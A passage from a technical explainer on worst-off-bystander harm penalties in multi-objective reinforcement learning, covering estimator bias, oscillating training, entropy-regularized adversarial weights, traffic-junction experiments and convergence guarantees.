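Using only one bystander's gradient loses the most information when the bystanders' interests agree. If a delivery robot drives too fast, it endangers everyone on the pavement, and all of their gradients point in roughly the same direction. With ten bystanders and independent noise, averaging the ten gradients would cut the variance of the update to a tenth. Averaging would also need no extra computation in the backward pass, because any fixed weighted sum of harms is still one number per episode. When the gradients conflict, as A's and B's do, the average can be the wrong direction for the worst-off bystander, so there is a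 better reason to ignore the other measurements.

Theory suggests that a learner can handle many objectives with little extra data if it keeps the data it collects. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies how many simulator queries a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy for every weighted mixture of $m$ known rewards. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $m$, so going from 10 bystanders to 1,000 would multiply that part of the query count by about three rather than by 100. The result applies to small environments with a simulator that can start from any state. An agent that learns from its own episodes doesn't have this advantage, and a one-hot update makes learning harder still because it uses each batch for one bystander and then discards it.

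### Slower convergence

A kink also slows training down, even with exact gradients. Suppose the objective $L(\theta)$ is convex, the starting point is at distance $R$ from a solution $\theta^*$, and no subgradient is longer than $G$. One step of size $\eta$ along a subgradient gives

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,\big(L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\big) + \eta^2G^2 .$$

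So a small enough step brings the parameters closer to the solution, even when it temporarily raises the worst harm. Adding up $T$ steps shows that the average error is at most

$$\frac{R^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

The second term doesn't shrink with more training, so a fixed step size leaves a permanent error. The best step size for a planned run of $T$ steps is $R/(G\sqrt{T})$, which gives an error of $RG/\sqrt{T}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. In a smooth convex problem, the gradient shrinks near the solution, so the step size can stay fixed and about $1/\varepsilon$ steps are enough. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps without smoothness and 100 with it.

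Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for subgradient methods on the max-min objective. They reduce the error to roughly $1/T$ by updating weights over the objectives alongside the policy. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every state-action pair, and it applies to the average of the returns over training rather than to the final policy.

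Neither rate is guaranteed for a neural network, because both rely on convexity. The worst average harm is convex in the visit counts from the previous section but generally not in the policy's parameters. For example, if the agent chooses Spare A with probability $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and Spare B otherwise, B's average harm is $3x$, an S-shaped curve in $\theta$ that isn't convex. Bai and colleagues point out that a concave function of returns is still non-concave in the parameters, so standard convex theory doesn't apply directly. Zimmer and colleagues call their training problem convex because the welfare functions are concave, but that only makes it convex in terms of returns.

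That means a neural policy's training run can stall before reaching the best policy, and the theory can't predict how long a good result will take. Training won't necessarily be slower than these rates, though.

### The largest estimate is too high

So far we have assumed that the agent knows each bystander's average harm. In practice it estimates each $H_i$ from a batch, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one whose error is positive. If ten bystanders have the same true average harm and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest estimate is on average about $1.54\sigma$ too high. This bias is $0.56\sigma$ with two bystanders and $2.51\sigma$ with a hundred.

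Larger batches shrink $\sigma$ slowly. If one episode's harm has a standard deviation of $s$, a batch of $n$ episodes has $\sigma = s/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting the bias to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes.

The overestimate does damage mainly because it is larger for policies whose harms vary more. In the running example, the true scores are 1.5 for the coin toss and 2 for Split. The next table shows the average score a designer would give the coin toss by using the larger of the two batch averages.

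| Episodes in batch | Coin toss, average score | Split, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 2 |

With five episodes or fewer, the worse policy gets the better average score.

Small batches can change the training objective. If the agent uses a single episode both to pick the worst-off bystander and to estimate the gradient, it trains on the average of each episode's worst harm, so it learns Split when the designer wanted the coin toss. Using separate batches for the two steps avoids this. In the running example, training then moves towards the coin toss even with one-episode batches.

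### Picking the wrong bystander

Near a tie, noise often determines which bystander the agent identifies as worst-off. Suppose A's true average harm is higher than B's by a gap $\Delta$, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent mistakes B for the worst-off with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 24% for a gap of $\sigma$ and 8% for a gap of $2\sigma$. Mistakes are more likely with more bystanders. If one bystander's true average harm is $\sigma$ higher than that of nine equally harmed others, the agent picks one of the nine about two-thirds of the time.

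Choosing the wrong bystander near a tie is less serious than it looks from these numbers. In a convex problem, if a bystander's harm is within $\Delta$ of the largest, the gradient of that bystander's harm is a valid subgradient up to an error of $\Delta$. The gap therefore limits the damage from a mistake, and noise rarely hides a large gap. Mistakes also vary from batch to batch, so some cancel.

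They don't cancel completely. With separate batches, the expected update is

$$\sum_i P(\text{agent picks } i)\,\nabla_\theta H_i ,$$

so noise turns the one-hot weights into a mixture. Suppose the best policy has A and B tied, and the mixture that makes their gradients cancel has weight 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. At an exact tie the agent picks each of them half of the time, so the expected update isn't zero and training moves away from the solution. It settles where the agent picks A 80% of the time, which requires A's average harm to be $1.19\sigma$ above B's. Smaller learning rates don't remove this gap, but less noisy estimates do.

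### Why small batches can't give an unbiased gradient

For total harm, the bystander weights are constants, and a single episode gives an unbiased gradient estimate. For the worst average harm, the weights depend on expected harms that the agent has to estimate. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, face the same difficulty when they consider training a policy on its worst expected loss across several possible decision rules. The largest of several expectations is not an expectation over episodes. Even with a softened maximum, the gradient is biased for any finite number of episodes because its weights come from sampled estimates, though the bias disappears in the limit.

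For the hard maximum, no formula can solve this with a fixed number of episodes. Suppose that under the current policy B suffers a harm of 1 in exactly half of all episodes, and A suffers a harm of 1 with unknown probability $p$. The correct weight on A is 0 when $p$ is below one half and 1 when $p$ is above it. Any estimate the agent computes from $n$ independent observations of A has an expected value that is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. A polynomial can't jump from 0 to 1, so the expected value must be wrong for some $p$.

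If the penalty is smoother, the bias can be measured and reduced. The standard approach, the plug-in estimate, treats the estimated returns as exact when calculating the partial derivatives. Bai and colleagues prove that its bias falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that keeping the bias below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes per update. Existing analyses then arrive at a total of about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary reinforcement learning.

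Guidobene, Benedetti and Arapovic (2025), in *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also track how the number of samples needed grows with the number of objectives. They object that Bai and colleagues assume a fixed limit on the gradient's variance, even though the variance may grow with each added objective. The table lists the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy under each analysis, where $K$ is the number of objectives and constants and logarithms are omitted.

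| Analysis | Method | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Plug-in policy gradient | $K^4/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Guidobene and colleagues | The same method, different assumptions | $K^6/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Guidobene and colleagues | Estimates carried between updates | $K^5/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ganesh and Aggarwal | Multilevel Monte Carlo | $1/\varepsilon^2$ (growth with $K$ left out) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because both results from Guidobene and colleagues assume a policy flexible enough to move its returns directly towards the best ones. All the rows give upper bounds, and some are very loose. The full bound from Bai and colleagues contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^8$, which is $10^{16}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bounds are more useful for showing how requirements grow as the error shrinks. Halving the error multiplies a $1/\varepsilon^4$ bound by 16 and a $1/\varepsilon^2$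 bound by 4.

None of these guarantees covers the hard maximum, because they all require the partial derivatives of $f$ to change gradually with the returns. Those of the maximum jump between 0 and 1 at a tie. Smoothing the maximum meets the requirement but changes the objective.

### Ways to reduce the error

The simplest remedy is a larger batch, which reduces both the noise and the chance of picking the wrong bystander. The designer can also use the extra episodes only to choose the bystander or weights, and make that choice rarely. When Iqbal and Rainforth needed one policy to serve two decision makers, they tried 21 different weightings and kept the one that gave the worse-served decision maker the best result on 20,000 validation episodes. This doesn't scale to many bystanders, because a grid with the same spacing for ten of them has about ten million weightings.

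Another option is to train a value estimate for each bystander, which predicts that bystander's future harm from the current state. Every episode then improves all $K$ estimates, so the agent keeps some of the information that the one-hot gradient leaves out and has a prediction ready when somebody else becomes worst-off. The estimates can also reduce gradient noise, since the agent can compare the harm that followed an action with the harm it expected. But a value network can be wrong in ways that more episodes don't fix. Zimmer and colleagues prove that their method converges only to within some distance of the best result, and that this distance depends on the errors in its estimates of returns and of the effects of actions.

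Running averages reuse old batches. After each batch, the agent moves its estimate of $H_i$ a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the new batch's estimate. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a policy that barely changes, this reduces noise as much as averaging 19 batches. But the average also includes harms caused by earlier policies. If the policy has just changed to protect A, A may still appear worst-off for several updates, which can make training overshoot.

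Guidobene and colleagues correct for this delay. They run new episodes under the current policy to estimate its returns, then reweight the same episodes to estimate the previous policy's returns. They add the difference between the two estimates to the previous running estimate. Since both estimates come from the same episodes and the two policies are similar, most of the noise cancels. They use separate batches for the returns and the gradient, and restart from a large batch at regular intervals. In their experiments, which included a server-queue problem with eight objectives, this method beat the plug-in policy gradient in every setting.

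Multilevel Monte Carlo achieves the low bias of a huge batch while running few episodes on average. Ganesh and Aggarwal first make a rough estimate of the weights from one episode. They then draw a level $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$, run $2^q$ episodes, and calculate the weights twice, once from all of these episodes and once from the first half. They multiply the difference by $2^q$ and add it to the rough estimate. The multiplication makes up for how rarely each level occurs, so on average the corrected estimate equals the estimate from the largest batch allowed. With a limit of 1,024 episodes, the agent gets the bias of a 1,024-episode batch from an average of about 10 episodes. Individual estimates are noisier, but unlike bias, this noise averages out over many updates. If $f$ is smooth enough that its second derivatives also change gradually, the plug-in bias falls as $1/B$ with batch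 size $B$, and Ganesh and Aggarwal reach the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ without the corrections.

This method works badly near ties when the penalty uses a hard maximum. If A and B are tied and their errors are normal, the full batch and its first half disagree about who is worst-off a quarter of the time, however large the batch is. The agent then adds a correction as large as the batch, such as +1,024 to one bystander's weight and −1,024 to the other's. The variance therefore grows in proportion to the largest batch allowed, while for a smooth penalty it grows only with the logarithm of that size. Away from ties, a large batch and its first half almost always agree, so the method works well where the right bystander was already easy to pick.

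### Bystanders the agent rarely meets

All of these estimates are worse for bystanders who appear in few episodes. The designer first has to decide whether to average a bystander's harm over all episodes or only over those in which the bystander is present. Suppose a wheelchair user is present in 1% of a delivery robot's episodes and suffers a harm of 10 each time, while another pedestrian is always present and suffers 0.2. Averaged over all episodes, the wheelchair user's harm is 0.1, so the penalty protects the other pedestrian. To protect the wheelchair user, the designer has to average each bystander's harm over the episodes in which they are present.

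That choice leaves very little data. A batch of 64 episodes has a 53% chance of not including the wheelchair user at all, which leaves the agent with no new estimate of the harm to that person. If the agent treats the missing harm as zero, the wheelchair user never counts as the worst-off in those batches. If it keeps the old estimate, that estimate may come from a policy it stopped using long ago.

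When the wheelchair user does appear, it is usually in only one episode, so the estimate of their harm is eight times as noisy as for someone present in all 64, and noisier estimates are more often the largest. Suppose the wheelchair user and nine bystanders who are always present have the same true harm, and one episode's harm is equally variable for all of them. The agent will pick the wheelchair user as the most harmed in about 43% of the batches where they appear once, compared with 10% if all the estimates were equally noisy. The update then relies on a gradient from one episode. So the agent ignores the wheelchair user in about half of its batches, and in many of the others it reacts strongly to a single event.

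In a simulator, the designer can fix much of this by making rare bystanders appear more often and averaging each person's harm separately. Outside a simulator, the agent can use one value network for all bystanders, so its experience with other pedestrians helps it predict harm to the wheelchair user. This works only to the extent that the robot's behaviour affects them in similar ways, but a kerb that a walking pedestrian steps over can stop a wheelchair.

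## Why does training swing between bystanders, and what stops it?

Training can fail to settle on a policy even when the agent has exact values for every bystander's harm. Each update reduces the harm to the worst-off bystander, often by increasing the harm to another, and the next update reverses the change.

The first two actions of the running example show this. Suppose the agent chooses Spare A with probability $p$ and Spare B otherwise. A's average harm is $3(1-p)$ and B's is $3p$, so the worst average harm is $3\max(p,\,1-p)$. As before, a coin toss ($p = 1/2$) gives the lowest value, 1.5.

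If the agent adjusts $p$ directly with a step size of 0.1, every update moves $p$ by 0.3, because the slope is always 3 or −3.

| Update | $p$ | A's harm | B's harm | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Down 0.3 to help B |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | Up 0.3 to help A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Down 0.3 to help B |

The agent alternates between these two policies forever, and its worst average harm alternates between 1.8 and 2.1. More training doesn't help, because the slope is as steep near the solution as it is far away.

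### Smaller steps and averages

A smaller step size makes the swings smaller but doesn't stop them. With a step size of 0.01, the agent eventually alternates between $p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.48$, where the worst average harm is 1.53 and 1.56 respectively.

Steps that keep shrinking end the cycle. If the step size at update $t$ is $0.1/t$, then after 100 updates $p$ is within 0.003 of the coin toss. But an agent with tiny steps adapts slowly. If the robot started working on a new street after 10,000 updates and the best $p$ shifted by 0.1, the agent would need about 4,000 more updates to catch up.

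The other remedy is to average the policies. The average of 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.45, which has a worst average harm of 1.65, lower than either policy in the cycle. This works because the worst average harm is convex in $p$, so the harm at the average policy can't exceed the average of the two harms, 1.95.

Theorists therefore distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all policies so far approaches the solution as training continues, while last-iterate convergence means that the current policy does. Last-iterate convergence implies average-iterate convergence, but the cycle shows that the average can converge even when the current policy doesn't.

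### Why it is awkward to average neural networks

With one probability, averaging is trivial. With a neural network, averaging the parameters doesn't average the behaviour. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0,\,w_1x) + v_2\max(0,\,w_2x).$$

If $w_1 = v_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = v_2 = -1$, the output is $x$. Swapping the two units changes the parameters but not the output. Averaging the two sets of parameters makes every parameter zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

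An exact method is to store the policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode, so that every bystander's average harm is the average over the stored policies. Zhou and colleagues' max-min algorithm returns a randomly chosen past policy, although its guarantee covers only average returns. A designer who draws one policy and deploys it permanently could get one from either half of the cycle. Drawing again for each episode keeps the guarantee, but the designer has to store every network. Using one policy for a whole episode also concentrates harm, because one bystander may suffer throughout. In the earlier two-step example, tossing one coin per episode instead of one per step raised the average worst harm from 4.5 to 6.

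Producing the policies can also take a lot of computation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) treats warehouse planning as a search over probability distributions of policies. Each round of the search requires solving a separate reinforcement learning problem with a deep Q-network.

### A game between the policy and the weights

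To see what would make the last policy settle, it helps to rewrite the penalty with bystander weights:

$$\min_\pi \max_i H_i(\pi) = \min_\pi \max_{w} \sum_i w_i H_i(\pi).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of several harms is highest when all the weight is on the largest one. The right-hand side describes a two-player game. One player picks the policy to lower the weighted harm, and the other, usually called the adversary, picks the weights to raise it. The adversary is a rule for updating the $K$ weights. For any fixed weights, the weighted harm is an ordinary penalty, so any standard algorithm can train the policy.

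The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the two-action example, the policy chooses between the actions by coin toss and the adversary weights the bystanders equally. The one-hot update corresponds to an adversary that moves all the weight to the worst-off bystander after every policy update.

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, solved such a game by building it up gradually. Their algorithm starts with one policy and one agent and computes the equilibrium. It then adds any policy that does better against the current weights, and any agent who is worse off under the current mix of policies, and solves the game again. It stops when there is nothing to add. In the running example, it could start with Spare A and bystander A, add bystander B, then add Spare B, and stop at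 the coin toss.

This avoids swinging because the algorithm keeps its old policies and calculates the best mix of them. In a factory problem with four agents, maximising the total return left the worst-off agent with 117. The fairest policy gave each agent 251 and lowered the total by only 3%. The game method reached 240 in 35 seconds, while linear programming took 22 minutes to find the optimum. But the result is again a mix of stored policies, and the algorithm must find a new best policy in every round.

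### Why gradual weights still circle

A cheaper approach is to update one policy and one set of weights together, a little at a time. With weight $w$ on A, the weighted harm in the two-action example is

$$3w(1-p) + 3(1-w)p = 1.5 - 6\,(p-\tfrac12)(w-\tfrac12).$$

For a step size $\eta$, the gradient updates are

$$p \leftarrow p + 6\eta\,(w-\tfrac12), \qquad w \leftarrow w - 6\eta\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

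Suppose $p$ starts above one half, so that B is worse off than A. B's weight rises and the policy begins to favour B. When the two harms become equal, the policy has reached the solution, but B's weight is still well above one half, so the policy keeps moving and A becomes worse off than B.

With $\eta = 0.01$, the pair goes round the solution about once every 105 updates, and its distance from the solution grows by 0.18% per update. Gradual weights therefore replace the sudden jumps with a slow outward spiral. In this example, four changes can affect that spiral:

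- **Entropy terms** reward both players for staying close to even probabilities, which pulls $p$ and $w$ back towards the middle.
- **Memory in the weights** makes each new set of weights depend on the previous set, so that one batch can't move all the weight at once.
- **Optimistic updates** use twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which anticipates how the other player is moving.
- **A slower adversary** gives the policy time to respond before the weights change much.

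The plain gradient updates already have memory, so memory alone isn't enough. The table shows what the other changes do near the solution.

| Updates, with policy step size 0.01 | Distance from solution, per update |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | +0.18% |
| Optimistic gradients | −0.18% |
| Entropy coefficient of 0.25 for both players | −0.82% |
| Entropy coefficient of 0.01 for both players | +0.14% |
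| The same, with an adversary step size of 0.0001 | −0.018% |

A weak entropy term stops the spiral only if the adversary is slow enough. A slow adversary doesn't help much without an entropy term, because the best response is to choose Spare B every time when the weight on A is below one half, and Spare A every time when it is above. A policy that responds fully therefore jumps from one to the other when the weight crosses one half, however slowly the weight moves. The entropy term makes that change gradual.

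Zhou and colleagues use optimistic mirror descent, a form of the optimistic method. They take a trial step from the current policy and weights, which they call the anchor, and calculate the gradients at the trial point. They then return to the anchor and take the real step with those gradients. This gives them the faster rate mentioned earlier. In 2022 they described last-iterate convergence as an open research topic.

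### Park and colleagues: search over the weights

Park and colleagues take the slow adversary furthest. They treat the weights as the main unknown and try to give each set of weights a policy that is close to the best one for it. In terms of harm, they look for the weights under which the lowest achievable weighted harm is as high as possible. In the running example with all three actions, that quantity is

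$$\min\{\,3(1-w),\; 3w,\; 2\,\},$$

where the entries belong to Spare A, Spare B and Split. It peaks at $w = \tfrac12$ with a value of 1.5, the correct worst average harm.

Spare A and Spare B tie at those weights, so the agent still needs the entropy bonus to reach the coin toss. Park and colleagues also prove that the bonus removes the kinks from the function of the weights, so the function has a gradient everywhere.

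They estimate that gradient by trial. Each round of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run episodes with the current policy, which comes from a "soft" Q-network (one trained with the entropy bonus), and store the data.
2. Add small random changes to the current weights to make $N$ new sets of weights.
3. Copy the Q-network $N$ times and train each copy for one gradient step with its own weights on the stored data.
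4. Calculate the value that each copy predicts from the starting states.
5. Fit a straight-line regression of these values on the weights, and use its slope as the gradient.
6. Discard the copies, move the weights along the gradient, and adjust them so that they are non-negative and sum to 1.
7. Train the main Q-network with the new weights.

At the traffic junction from the earlier comparison, the method learned weights of 0.43 and 0.30 for the busy north and south roads and 0.15 and 0.12 for the east and west roads. When the experimenters kept the weights equal instead of learning them, the gap between busy and quiet roads widened. The regression needed about 20 copies to give an accurate gradient.

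Those copies take a lot of compute, but there is a simpler way to get the gradient. When the policy is optimal for the current weights, small changes to the policy have no first-order effect on the value. To first order, a small change in the weights therefore affects the value only directly. The slope with respect to bystander $i$'s weight is $H_i$, which the agent can estimate from its own episodes.

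### Byeon and colleagues: ERAM and ARAM

Byeon and colleagues use the estimated returns in this way. Their first algorithm, ERAM (Entropy-Regularized Adversary for Max-min), updates the policy and the weights once per round, without an inner search. For neural networks, the policy update is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. The agent applies it to the weighted sum of the objectives. The weight update, written in terms of harm, is

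$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\big(w_i\,e^{\lambda H_i}\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_j \big(w_j\,e^{\lambda H_j}\big)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda\tau_w}.$$

The factor $e^{\lambda H_i}$ raises the weights of the more harmed bystanders, and the step size $\lambda$ sets how quickly. The old weight $w_i$ carries over the effect of earlier harms. The power $\beta$ is below 1, so it moves the weights towards equality, and the entropy coefficient $\tau_w$ sets how strongly. Group DRO similarly multiplies its weights by an exponential.

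Suppose the weights are equal and $p = 0.6$, so A's average harm is 1.2 and B's is 1.8. The one-hot update would give B all the weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2/3$, ERAM raises B's weight from 0.50 to 0.51. If the policy never changed, B's weight would level off at 0.53.

The second algorithm, ARAM (Adaptively Regularized Adversary for Max-min), replaces the pull towards equal weights with a pull towards a reference that changes during training. It multiplies the numerator above by $c_i^{1-\beta}$, where

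$$c_i \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\,h_{i,t}\,h_{i^*,t}\,]\big)$$

and $i^*$ is the worst-off bystander in the latest batch. Bystanders who suffer at the same steps as the worst-off one therefore get more weight. If a robot's speed endangers three pedestrians together, the update uses data from all three. Byeon and colleagues describe $c$ as capturing correlation, but it is an average product that nobody has centred or rescaled, so it also favours bystanders whose harms are simply large.

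### The traffic-signal experiments

Byeon and colleagues tested both algorithms in three versions of the simulated junction described earlier, again with negative waiting times as rewards. In Base-4, each road has one objective, and most traffic runs north–south. Asym-4 also has one objective per road, but traffic is uneven between opposite directions. Asym-16 has the same uneven traffic but one objective for each of 16 lanes.

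The experimenters compared six methods. One-hot PPO, which is ERAM without the entropy term or the memory, puts all the weight on the objective that is currently worst. Q-learning on the minimum, from the earlier comparison, optimizes a surrogate, the average worst harm. The table gives each method's smallest average return, found separately for each of five training runs and then averaged. Higher values are better.

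| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1160 | −2696 | −15043 |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2732 | −17334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1681 | −3510 | −23663 |
| One-hot PPO | −1731 | −3501 | −21663 |
| Q-learning on the minimum | −1838 | −3053 | −17792 |
| Averaged reward | −2774 | −4245 | −27499 |

The fairest test of damping compares ERAM with one-hot PPO, because both use the same policy update. ERAM's worst waiting cost was 20% to 22% lower in each setting. Part of that reduction may come from tuning, since the experimenters chose ERAM's two weight parameters from 63 combinations for each version of the junction, and a one-hot update has no such parameters to tune.

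The surrogate did better than its objective would suggest. In both uneven settings, Q-learning on the minimum beat one-hot PPO and Park and colleagues' method, although both of those optimize the worst average return directly. In Asym-16 it came within 3% of ERAM. One likely reason is that the surrogate's reward is fixed, so the policy doesn't have to keep adjusting to changing weights. The surrogate is also close to the true objective if the same lane has the longest waits in most episodes. Swinging between bystanders can therefore hurt results more than training steadily on a slightly wrong objective.

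Taking the minimum separately for each run also matters. Suppose half of the runs in the running example end at Spare A and half at Spare B. Averaging the harms over runs first gives 1.5 for each bystander, which looks perfect, although every trained policy has a worst average harm of 3. Park and colleagues averaged over runs first, which gives their method a score of −17754 in Asym-16 instead of −23663, so different runs must have left different lanes worst-off. ARAM's score changes much less, from −15043 to −14399.

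ERAM and ARAM also trained about three times as fast as Park and colleagues' method, which has to update 20 copies of its network. They took about as long to train as one-hot PPO, so the damping adds almost no computation.

| Training time in minutes | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERAM | 111 | 87 | 356 |
| ARAM | 120 | 87 | 365 |
| One-hot PPO | 122 | 85 | 394 |
| Park and colleagues | 346 | 241 | 1125 |

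The most direct evidence about swinging comes from much smaller problems. Byeon and colleagues plotted training on three randomly generated environments, chosen as representative, each with two states, two actions and two objectives. ERAM's value levelled off near the true optimum in all three, while the earlier method's value kept oscillating. The researchers did not publish a similar plot for the junction, so the traffic results show better final scores but do not directly show that less swinging caused them.

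The tuning results are mixed on how much memory matters. ERAM was sensitive to $\beta$ near 0, where the update ignores the old weights. But the best setting for ARAM in Asym-16 was $\beta = 0.01$, which leaves almost no memory. With 16 lanes, the changing reference was apparently the main thing that stopped the swinging.

### Does the guarantee apply to useful settings?

Byeon and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for ERAM when the policy is a table and the agent can evaluate it exactly. The errors in the policy, the weights and the values shrink at least as fast as $(1-\varepsilon^2/2)^t$, where the policy's step size is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the adversary's to $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the error halves about every 14,000 updates. If the agent's value estimates are off by up to $\delta$, a permanent error proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon^2$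 remains, so smaller steps require more accurate estimates.

The policy converges to the solution of the game with entropy terms, which can differ from the solution of the original problem. The running example hides this because its solution already has equal weights. Suppose instead that Spare A harms B by 3 but Spare B harms A by only 1. The best policy chooses Spare A a quarter of the time, which gives both bystanders an average harm of 0.75. The weights that support this policy are 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. The adversary's entropy term pulls them towards equality and, leaving aside the policy's own entropy bonus, raises the worst average harm to

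$$0.75 + 0.27\,\tau_w \quad \text{for } \tau_w \text{ up to about } 0.91.$$

Beyond that, the agent always chooses Spare B and A's harm is 1, exactly as if the designer had penalised total harm. A coefficient of 0.1 does little damage, but a coefficient of 1 removes the protection for the worst-off bystander. More generally, Byeon and colleagues say that the gap between the two games' optimal values is at most proportional to the coefficients, so the coefficients have to be small.

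But their convergence theorem requires a large one:

$$\tau_w \;\ge\; \frac{12K\,\big(r_{\max} + \tau\log|A|\big)^2}{\tau\,(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ is the entropy coefficient for the policy. In the example with harms of 3 and 1, even the most favourable $\tau$ and a discount factor near zero give a minimum of about 200.

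The requirement is far larger in the experiments. The small random environments had rewards of up to 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, and the experimenters set both coefficients to 0.05. With two objectives and two actions, the theorem requires $\tau_w$ to be at least $3 \times 10^{10}$. With $\tau_w$ that large, the two weights at the solution would differ by at most about one part in 80 million, so the agent would be training on the plain average. Choosing the most favourable $\tau$ lowers the requirement only to about $2 \times 10^8$ and makes the policy much more random.

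So the theorem guarantees convergence only where the penalty is practically a penalty on total harm. ERAM may still converge at smaller coefficients, because the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. At a coefficient of 0.05, the distance from equilibrium fell quickly on average over 50 random environments of each of three sizes. The evidence for last-iterate convergence at useful settings is therefore experimental, and it comes from environments with at most four states. Lowering the coefficient gradually during training might give both convergence and a penalty close to worst-case harm, but as the spiral shows, a weaker entropy term needs smaller steps or a slower adversary.

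### Later work on the same problem

Several 2026 papers seek last-iterate guarantees in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) seeks convergence without regularisation, which would remove the conflict over $\tau_w$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) studies multiplicative weights with optimistic steps. An adversary could use such an update for bystander weights, but a neural network policy would still not meet the theory's usual assumptions.

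Learning from samples makes the problem harder. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies players who see payoffs only for the actions they take. It cites an earlier result for simpler games with this kind of feedback, where the last policy's error after $T$ rounds shrinks at a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 would then take 100 million rounds. The paper also cites a proof that in some smooth games the last policy approaches the solution more slowly than the average does, so a designer who wants a single usable policy may have to train longer.

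An adversary that responds perfectly doesn't solve the problem either. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) alternates between improving the policy and calculating the exact worst-case reward for it. The paper says a direct convergence bound is hard to derive and claims only an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring little improvement.

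*Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) trains the adversary as a second policy that depends on the state, with entropy terms for both players. It defines a "response gap" as the amount by which the current adversary falls short of the worst case. The adversary's updates are meant to reduce this gap, but an update to the allocation policy can widen it. For a harm penalty, the gap is the largest harm minus the weighted harm. If the weights are equal and $p = 0.6$, the weighted harm is 1.5 and B's average harm is 1.8, so the gap is 0.3. If $p$ then rises to 0.7, B's average harm rises to 2.1 and the gap doubles to 0.6, but a designer who plots only the weighted penalty would still see 1.5.

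## What happens when the worst-off bystander cannot be helped?

Training oscillates when the agent can always lower the worst-off bystander's harm by changing its behaviour, but when it can't, the agent stops learning from the penalty. Suppose the running example includes a third bystander, C, who suffers a harm of 4 whatever the agent does. C might be a pedestrian who slipped on the ice before the delivery robot arrived.

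| Action | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to C | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Spare B | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Split | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The largest harm is 4 for every action, so it is also 4 for every mixture of them. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and the agent learns nothing about A and B. The agent could still lower the worse of A's and B's average harms to 1.5 by choosing its action with a coin toss, but that would not reduce the penalty.

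The agent then chooses the action with the highest task reward. Suppose a fourth action, Rush, harms A and B by 4 each and earns 0.1 more task reward than the others. The agent learns to choose Rush every time, which raises the total harm from 7 to 12. Increasing the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the penalty is $4\lambda$ for every action. Harm to A or B changes the penalty only if it exceeds the harm to C.

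If C's harm varies by chance, it matters whether the agent is trained on the worst average harm or the average worst harm. Suppose C's harm is 0 in half of the episodes and 8 in the rest. The worst average harm is still 4 for all four actions. But the average worst harm is 5 for Split, 5.5 for Spare A or Spare B, and 6 for Rush, because A or B is worst-off when C is unharmed. An agent trained on the average worst harm still gets a signal, but the differences between actions are half what they would be if C were never harmed.

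### Harm that only looks irreducible

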